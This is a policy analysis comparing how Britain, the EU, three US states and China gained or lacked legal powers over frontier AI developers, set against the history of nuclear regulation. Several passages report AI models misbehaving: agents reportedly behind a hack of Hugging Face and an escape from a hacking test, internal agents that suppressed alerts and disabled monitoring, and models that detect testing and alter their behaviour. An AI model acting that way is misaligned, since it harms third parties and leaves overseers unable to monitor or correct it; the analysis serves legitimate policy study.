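The UK AI Security Institute depends on invitations, but in 2026 it obtained access to frontier models earlier than the EU did. In the EU, access went to ENISA, the bloc's cybersecurity agency, which has no powers of its own under Articles 91 to 93.

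| Model | UK AI Security Institute | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Published a test in April, within six days of Anthropic's announcement | Anthropic offered ENISA access before August |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Tested it, with findings public in October | ENISA was testing it by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested it in early September | ENISA was testing it by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic declined to submit it before release | No public record of access |

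Britain's lead over the Commission was largest in the spring. In May the Commission was still holding talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechStory (2026), and could not yet compel either company to show it anything. By September the gap for GPT-6 Astra was only days. It is hard to judge from this how deep each side's access went, because neither has published exactly what its testers could see.

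The Office's legal route would probably have been slower than the British test of Mythos Preview, because officials would have had to consult the member states, issue a decision and give Anthropic time to comply. The power to require access is more valuable when a company refuses. If Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 in the EU but denied the Office access, the Commission could require it and fine the company for withholding it. To use this power before a release, the Office would first have to win the argument about the testing exemption.

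The power to issue formal orders may have helped ENISA without anyone using it, because a company that expects an order has a reason to cooperate beforehand. But the power cannot fully explain Anthropic's cooperation, since the company offered ENISA access to Mythos before the power existed.

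## Laws in three US states and China that bind developers without a safety institute

California, Illinois, New York and China have all adopted binding rules for the companies that make AI models, but someone counting new AI institutes would find very little there. The EU founded a new office to supervise AI developers, while California, Illinois and China gave similar work to existing agencies and New York placed a new office inside its financial regulator.

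### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The three laws share most of their wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that together they set a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate in all three states. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

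All three laws apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in President Biden's order. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an unofficial copy of the California law, shows what such a company must do:

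- Publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days.
- Publish a report with each new model that summarises the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outsiders took part in it.
- Send the state a summary of the risks from models that the company uses internally, normally every three months.
- Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

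A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only cases where the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

The table compares the California law with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

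| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-force date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
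| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The main penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also publish basic facts about it and report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine if it doesn't. The fines are modest even for large developers. A fine of one million dollars is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest of them, whereas the EU can fine a company of that size about 3 per cent of its revenue.

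California's emergency office existed long before SB 53. The only new body in the law is a 14-member consortium that would plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The consortium would begin work only if the legislature funded it, and would dissolve after delivering one report. Someone counting new bodies could therefore record the consortium, which has no authority over developers, and overlook the duties that bind them.

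New York did create an office of its own, inside its department of financial services. The office can write regulations, ask for further reports and charge developers for its running costs. After a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes some of the Act's provisions as a marked departure from the California law. The office would add one to a count of new institutions, unless the count overlooked offices within existing departments.

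### Inspection and the power to stop a model

None of the three laws lets an official examine a model before its release or stop the release. New York came closest with the version its legislature passed in 2025. PauseAI UK's *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a briefing by a campaign group, notes that this version let the attorney general ask a court to block a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The group expected amendments to remove or weaken this power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and its section on violations provides only for financial penalties. The amendments also moved the starting date from ninety days after enactment to January 2027.

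New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current registration. This is a little like requiring prior permission, but the filing covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the laws give officials no ground for rejecting it because a model is dangerous.

The Illinois audit comes closest to compulsory access. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and show that auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The state receives only a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor only has to judge whether the company has complied with the law and describe its internal controls,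 so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year without having a model tested.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends laws of this type, calling mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Rapid change is a good argument against writing particular safety methods into a statute, since engineers may abandon them within a year. The argument is weaker against a power to halt a release, because a legislature can grant that power without specifying any method.

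### Enforcement in California

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force during 2026. The first public accusation of a violation came in February, when The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company did not appear to have applied them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported. The Midas Project could not take the question to court itself, because only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties.

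The larger case followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states wrote that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. He served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

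Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company said its models were responsible for the hack. He accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and calls its conduct a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

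The lawsuit's grounds, deception and public nuisance, are much older than SB 53, so the state may not yet have imposed a fine under the new law. Bonta's demand for information and his request for a court order came from an office that was not created to deal with AI. If he wins, the court could make OpenAI change how it develops models, which the penalties in SB 53 cannot directly do. Such lawsuits are slow, however, and this one began only after the models had broken into another company.

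It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. A critical safety incident normally involves death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether escaping a hacking test fits that description. A later discovery seems to fit better. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Whether that materially increased catastrophic risk is also debatable.

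### How California might check what companies report

In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, while government bodies verify the claims. They regard the law as a first step and call for more capacity to evaluate models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. They also want California to prepare for AI that automates AI research. Officials still have to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports need attention first.

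In this approach, the provisions for trusting companies are better developed than those for verifying what they report. California's officials can compare a company's report with its framework, hear from whistleblowers whom SB 53 protects, and use subpoenas during an investigation. SB 53 gives them no right to run their own tests to check a reported result. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are therefore right to list evaluation among the unfinished tasks, but even stronger testing organisations would need a company's consent unless the legislature gave them access.

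One of the report's writers has since joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Hirst and Hossain, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). Since suing OpenAI, Bonta has joined a state senator in proposing a bill to slow the development of AI (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

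### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Congress rejected one proposed ban. In November 2025 a group of 36 attorneys general opposed another, which supporters wanted to add to the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The Federal Communications Commission also opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws. California's attorney general opposed that inquiry too, in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

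President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation in December 2025. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes, and Illinois legislated the following summer. The order evidently did not deter either state. A federal statute would be a greater threat because it could displace the state laws, and some bills before Congress would do so.

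All three states would let a company meet its duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule, once the state has accepted that rule. Illinois will accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

### China's assessment and filing system

China had binding rules for generative AI before Britain or the United States announced a safety institute. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires companies to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice covers public chatbots.

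A technical standard of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, explains what the assessment involves. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The company samples its training data and rejects any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful.
2. It builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
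3. It tests refusals separately. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.
4. It submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them before the national office does.
5. If the service passes, the CAC adds it to a public list and the company may launch it.

The Chinese word for the procedure means "filing" or "putting on record", but for a public chatbot it works as permission to launch. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing companies' models with their own questions and that the review could take months. Once it had approval, Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, only 16 days after the rules took effect. The CAC had recorded 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025.

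When the CAC inspects a company, the company must explain its training data and algorithms and give officials technical help. The CAC can order a company to correct a fault or suspend its service, and can ask other agencies to block a foreign service that breaks the rules. Penalties come mainly from China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. China therefore has some form of every power on the checklist for binding authority, including the power to require prior permission, which the European AI Office lacks. The main limit is that the measures exempt research and internal use that involve no service to the public.

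### The Chinese safety network

In February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit, Chinese experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their country's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. The network includes Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese partner for discussions and joint research, and some of its members test models.

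The association has no regulatory powers, so it cannot demand a company's records, decide on a filing or delay a release. Some of its members advise the government, so it may influence the rules, but the CAC enforces them.

Counting only safety institutes would date the arrival of AI governance in China to February 2025, about 18 months after the filing rules took effect. But China had the legal power to keep a chatbot off the market before Britain, the United States or the EU. The two measures differ more for China than for any other AI case.

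### Content rules and catastrophic risks

One could object that the Chinese rules exist mainly to control what chatbots say, and the standard's list of 31 risks supports this view. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others involve matters such as trade secrets, personal rights and unreliable answers. None is specifically about whether a model can help make a biological weapon, hack a network without human direction or escape from its developer.

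The rules cover some dangerous uses indirectly. A model that must refuse illegal requests will probably refuse many requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The standard also urges developers to watch for long-term risks, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, but sets no pass mark for these. Even if it did, question-and-answer tests would reveal little about an agent that breaks into computers while carrying out a task. Because the measures exempt research, an escape like the one by OpenAI's agents during internal testing could happen before the duty to file applied.

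Unlike China's rules, the American state laws deal expressly with catastrophic risk and internal use. But state officials cannot hold back a model, while Chinese officials can hold back a chatbot because of its answers about politics. The checklist doesn't record what a power is for, so China gets full credit for requiring prior permission even though its assessment largely omits the dangers that safety institutes study.

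China could narrow this gap without a new agency. In September 2024 a standards committee under the CAC published the non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which covers weapons and loss of control. The CAC could turn some of that guidance into tests that a service must pass before launch. It would need methods for measuring dangerous abilities, and members of the safety network could advise on those.

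## What the measures show across the cases and in a survey of twenty jurisdictions

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so most governments have to deal with models built abroad. In August 2026 Schwab and colleagues published a survey of twenty jurisdictions in this position. The sample ranges from France, Britain and Japan to Kenya, Nigeria and Peru, and includes the European Union as a separate jurisdiction. None hosts a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. By outside estimates, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below it.

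Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites in June and July 2026. They found 101 documents that define general-purpose AI or address risks specific to it, including statutes, national strategies and bills that had not passed. They split each document into provisions, usually one per section. For each provision, they recorded who had to act, its legal force, and which of four subjects it covered: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

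The researchers also recorded where they found nothing. They could enter a "confirmed absence" only after checking every type of official source and showing the results to an outside expert who knew of no further document. Readers can therefore tell a country without a rule from a country that nobody examined. The data contain 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. The 205 cannot be a count of national gaps, because twenty jurisdictions and four subjects allow only 80. The survey's summary table, which lists a few subnational governments separately, has 25 empty cells, so most of the confirmed absences seem to mark a subject that a single document omits.

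Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these binding provisions and Brazil has 18. The survey reports that ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, but its lists show only nine, including France and Germany, which rely on EU law. The tenth is probably the United Arab Emirates, whose only two binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai.

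Binding provisions often do not cover the companies that build models. Britain's twelve binding provisions are in statutes on online safety and crime, and Brazil's govern courts, elections and criminal conduct. Only the EU and South Korea have binding law that requires a developer to evaluate its model. The 22 per cent share also depends on how much guidance governments publish. If they withdrew half of their non-binding provisions, it would rise to 36 per cent even with no new laws.

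The survey lists 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI. Almost four in five existed before they took on that role, and only nine count as dedicated AI regulators. That label is too strong for five of the nine, the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian safety institutes, because they have no enforcement powers.

Eleven jurisdictions have a safety institute or an equivalent body. The ten named institutes belong to Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland, and Schwab and colleagues write that no named institute has enforcement powers. The eleventh jurisdiction is the EU, whose AI Office can fine companies. The Office is a regulator that also tests models, and the survey does not class it as a named institute. Counting bodies would give all eleven jurisdictions credit, although only the EU's body has enforcement powers.

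The survey is a working paper and contains some errors. Its abstract lists only the EU as imposing a binding evaluation duty on developers, but the main text includes South Korea as well. The survey also describes Britain's 44 provisions as the most outside the EU, then gives Australia 45. These errors hardly affect the main result, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

The survey has other, more important limits. It covers jurisdictions chosen for their range, so its percentages do not represent the world as a whole. It leaves out defence, national security and company pledges, and it ends on 30 July 2026, three days before the European Commission's enforcement powers began. Its categories come partly from the EU AI Act, which helps to explain why the EU covers them best. An AI model helped to extract 471 of the 587 records, although a researcher checked each one. Most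 importantly, the survey records what documents require and does not measure whether anyone obeys them.

### The cases side by side

The table gives the dates for the nuclear and AI cases. It leaves out summits and pledges, which would add founding dates but no powers.

| Case | Founding date | First power in force | First use | Whom it bound | Whom it did not bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | 24 January 1946 | None | None | Nobody | All states |
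| US Atomic Energy Commission | 1 August 1946 | August 1946 | Took over the wartime plants, 1 January 1947 | People, companies and other agencies in the US | The Commission itself |
| IAEA | 29 July 1957 | 29 July 1957, in agreed projects | First inspection, 1962 | States that asked for help or inspection | States that built plants without its help |
| Euratom | 1 January 1958 | 1 January 1958 | First inspections, May to December 1960 | Civil operators in six states | Military programmes |
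| China's filing rules | No new body | 15 August 2023 | By 31 August 2023, when Baidu opened its chatbot | Providers of public chatbots | Research and internal use |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | 1 November 2023 | None | None | Nobody | All developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | None | None | Nobody | All developers |
| US duty to report large training runs | No new body | Early 2024, until January 2025 | Early 2024 | Companies with very large models or clusters | Companies below the thresholds |
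| European AI Office | 24 January 2024 | 2 August 2026 | Information requests, 24 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Systems solely for defence; perhaps models still in testing |
| California's SB 53 | No new regulator | 1 January 2026 | No fine on record | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Developers below the training threshold |

Measured from Hiroshima and from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, AI governance in the United States was slightly ahead of nuclear governance by founding date. Vice-President Harris announced the AI Safety Institute 336 days after ChatGPT's release, while Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act 360 days after Hiroshima. But nuclear governance gained binding powers sooner. The Act supplied every power on the checklist at once, whereas the federal government took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to start requiring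 reports on large AI models, and then dropped the requirement. Four years after each starting date, the Atomic Energy Commission still had its powers, while no federal duty aimed at frontier AI models remained.

The international result also depends on the measure, but in the opposite direction. The UN founded its Atomic Energy Commission 171 days after Hiroshima, and the EU founded its AI Office 420 days after ChatGPT's release, so nuclear governance was faster at founding institutions. But AI governance was faster at gaining legal powers over companies. The AI Office's powers began three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, while Euratom's began more than twelve years after Hiroshima.

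AI's lead needs two qualifications. The EU already had an executive, a court and a single market when it wrote the AI Act, while Euratom's founders were still building such institutions. Euratom and the AI Office also began by using different powers. Euratom sent inspectors into plants between 28 and 36 months after its founding. The AI Office sent letters after 31 months, and by late November 2026 it had announced no compulsory evaluation.

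Other rankings change too. The IAEA was five months older than Euratom but carried out its first inspection more than a year later than Euratom did. China moves from late to first because its filing rules took effect 258 days after ChatGPT's release, earlier than any other legal power over AI in the table. At the global level, the choice of measure has not changed the result so far. Four years after each starting point, no worldwide body could inspect a country or company that refused.

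The contrast between fast AI institutes and slow nuclear control is therefore right when the institutes are compared with the IAEA, but it is mostly wrong about American law.

### Powers that do not produce control

Weighing legal powers can mislead as badly as counting institutions. The US Atomic Energy Commission had the strongest legal powers in the table, but they did not bind its own reactors, tests or weapons plants. AI laws contain similar gaps. Schwab and colleagues note that the EU AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and that comparable exemptions recur across their sample. South Korea's law lets a presidential decree define the exemption, so the government can change the law's scope without returning to parliament. A reader who fears commercial accidents can accept such gaps, but they remove most of the law's value for someone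 worried about military AI.

The measure can also miss control that exists without a binding law. The survey counts 25 provisions in Japan, none of them in hard law. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", partly because ministries influence who wins public contracts. In the Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. This evidence comes from a few experts, but it shows why we can't conclude from a zero on the checklist that companies are unconstrained.

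Financial regulation offers a better test of formal powers, because many countries have had regulators for decades. In an influential 2006 study, La Porta and colleagues scored each country's securities regulator on features such as independence, investigative powers and criminal sanctions. The scores had little connection with stock market size, and the World Bank concluded that public enforcement mattered less than private lawsuits and disclosure.

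Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, suspected that the scores for formal powers measured the wrong thing. They measured each regulator's staff relative to population and its budget relative to the economy, using a main sample of 38 countries for staff and 34 for budgets. When they repeated the earlier tests, staff or budget had a statistically significant link with larger markets in 14 of 16 results, compared with 3 of 12 for the formal powers score.

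France's regulator scored 0.77 out of 1 for formal powers, well above average, but had about a third of the average budget. The Dutch regulator had slightly below-average powers and well above-average resources. Jackson and Roe also found that two leading indexes of formal powers had a correlation of −0.11, so a regulator's score on one was almost no guide to its score on the other. People who score AI laws could have the same problem, especially if they add different kinds of powers into a single total.

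The study does not prove that staff create good markets. Jackson and Roe think causation runs both ways, since a country with many investors has more reason to pay for regulators. Market size is also a distant proxy for what matters in AI, which is whether officials prevent harm. Agencies with similar resources can also behave differently, as the American regulators did when they punished more firms than the British. Still, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) reports that later research also contradicted the claim that public enforcement has negligible effects.

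Jackson and Roe's finding makes the 36 staff of the European AI Office's evaluation unit as important as the office's power to inspect model weights. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman called the AI Act "fully enforced" and "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", KIberblick reports. By then the Commission had sent requests for information, the least demanding of its four powers. The finding supports the case for the British institute less than it might seem to, because every body in the data was a regulator. We therefore cannot learn from the study what a well-funded body achieves when it regulates nobody.

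Foreign developers are a further problem, because all the governments in the survey depend on companies they cannot license or tax at home. The EU can fine such a company or remove its model from the European market, but cannot stop it from training the model in California. How much this matters depends on what a rule makes the company change. Schwab and colleagues cite one analyst, Christoph, who argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents only for Europe. Another, Iradukunda, argues that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and that signatories would extend European standards to everyone because making a different version for each market would be expensive.

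Both views can be right about different duties. A company can limit a summary of training data to Europe, whereas a stronger defence against misuse may benefit all its customers. So far the public record of enforcement consists of requests for information, which gives little evidence for the more hopeful view.

### Institutions that copy a form

In *Looking Like a State*, the economic development researchers Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013) use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for when an organisation adopts the outward form of a successful one and so hides its failure to perform the same function. Governments and donors can reward the form because they can see it at once, while performance may take decades to improve.

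In one example, a foreign aid mission provided a modern courthouse in the Solomon Islands. Judges used it twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew. In India, a national programme raised school budgets and trained teachers, but researchers who returned to the same rural areas after twelve years found 48 per cent of teachers absent, the same share as before.

A country that founds an AI safety institute because its neighbours have one could make the same mistake. The British institute, however, had tested over 30 models within two years, so it does the work its name suggests and lacks only the authority to act on the results. The survey did not record how many models each of the other institutes has tested or what changed afterwards, so it cannot show whether they do this work too.

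Laws can also have little effect in practice. After its civil war, Mozambique adopted modern budget laws and an advanced information system. On an international scale, it averaged a B for its rules and a C for what officials did in practice. Pritchett and colleagues report that officials considered the new laws part of the problem, because the laws required management skills that the ministries did not have. Someone who measured only binding authority would have recorded the reform as a success.

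The theory has limits here because Pritchett and colleagues studied poor countries under pressure from donors, while the governments with the most active AI bodies are rich and generally competent. But a generally competent government can still lack skill in a new field. Most EU governments, for example, were late in naming a contact point for the AI Act.

### Whether capacity must come before powers

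Supporters of safety institutes can accept all this and still defend the order in which governments have acted. They argue that officials cannot write a sensible rule about dangerous models until somebody knows how to measure the danger, so an institute without powers may be the first step towards a law that works.

The survey supports part of this argument. Governments name sixteen methods of testing or checking AI, but in most provisions they do not say what a model must achieve to pass. Tests of how much a model adds to what a user could already do, which are central to judging biological risk, appear in only two documents, the EU's code and a paper by the British institute. Even an agency with full legal powers would struggle to enforce a duty to test for safety if nobody had defined what counts as failing the test.

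Rost explains why legal access to a system may not be enough if officials lack the skill to interpret what they obtain. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its method is a trade secret, but any trained statistician could check it if the company were forced to disclose it. Frontier models are harder to judge because some detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Even full access to their weights and training records may not reveal how they would behave outside the test.

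Pritchett and colleagues warn against "premature load bearing", which means giving a young organisation tasks beyond its ability. This can damage its legitimacy and stop it from learning. Marginal Revolution's *Premature Imitation and India's Flailing State* (2019) goes further, arguing that a state that copies more rules than it can apply breeds corruption and weakens itself. It recommends that such states rely more on markets. That advice doesn't suit catastrophic AI risks, which can fall on people who never bought the product, but the warning about overloading an agency applies to rich countries too.

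The history of the US Atomic Energy Commission fits the argument better than its dates suggest. It received sweeping powers within a year, but the state already had the expertise, because the commission inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, plants and trained people. In AI, private companies have most of the expertise, so governments have had to recruit testers first.

However, powers differ in how much capacity they need. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release requires expert judgement. Receiving a report that a model has broken into someone's computer requires much less, and officials learn from the reports what to look for. The US Commerce Department began collecting information about large training runs in early 2024, months before its institute had an agreement to test any unreleased model.

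The argument that governments are only waiting until they can judge models does not explain what they have done. If it did, one would expect them to adopt reporting duties first, but ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. Canada has no such duty, even though it has an institute that could study the reports. Only three provisions in the survey combine a deadline for reporting with a penalty for failing to report, two in EU law and one in a resolution about Brazilian courts.

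The EU built capacity without leaving its legal powers in doubt. Its negotiators agreed on special rules for powerful models in December 2023, a month before the Commission founded the AI Office, and the finished law set enforcement to start in August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. The Office also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. A government that needs time to learn can likewise pass the law now and delay the start of its strongest powers.

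### Dates that would settle the question

If founded bodies really are a first step, events should follow a particular order:

1. A government founds an institute.
2. The institute develops tests that others can repeat and uses them to find real dangers.
3. The legislature passes a law that relies on those tests.
4. The power comes into force.
5. Officials use it on a developer that would not have cooperated otherwise.

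The order alone is weak evidence, because a law might have come without the institute. One also has to compare countries that founded institutes with those that did not. In the survey, two of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, the EU and South Korea, have a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. None of the nine jurisdictions without such a body has that duty. This slightly favours the argument, but the numbers are small, and the EU agreed on its rules before it founded its Office. The same political will could have produced both the body and the duty.

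The claim that the British institute is a first step also needs a deadline, or its supporters can always reply that the law is still coming. The EU gave its Office powers over developers two and a half years after founding it. At that pace, the British institute would have gained powers in May 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the IAEA a broad inspection role twelve years and seven months after the agency was founded. At that pace, the institute would gain powers in June 2036. Anyone who makes the claim should be willing to name a year between those dates, although neither measure shows whether that would be soon enough, given how fast AI is improving.

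Britain has completed the first two steps. The argument will gain strong support if, before the chosen year, Parliament passes a law that requires access to models and uses the institute's methods. It will have failed for Britain if the year passes and the institute still depends on invitations for access. A law that followed a disaster and ignored the institute's work would also count against the argument, even though the legal power would have come after the institute was founded.

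In the United States, the test depends partly on which body receives the powers. The Schatz–Warner bill would put a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). CAISI, which is in the same department, would have been a useful step if Congress created the board and the board adopted CAISI's tests. If the board instead started again with its own staff and methods, CAISI's founding date would have been little help in predicting what came next.

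The survey lists no evaluation body in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil or Chile, but all four have drafted bills with compulsory duties for developers, so they offer a test of the capacity argument. If that argument is right and the bills pass, officials will leave the duties unused or apply them badly. If one of these countries instead obtained a developer's records and made the developer correct a fault within a year or two of its law taking effect, that would show that capacity did not need to come first.
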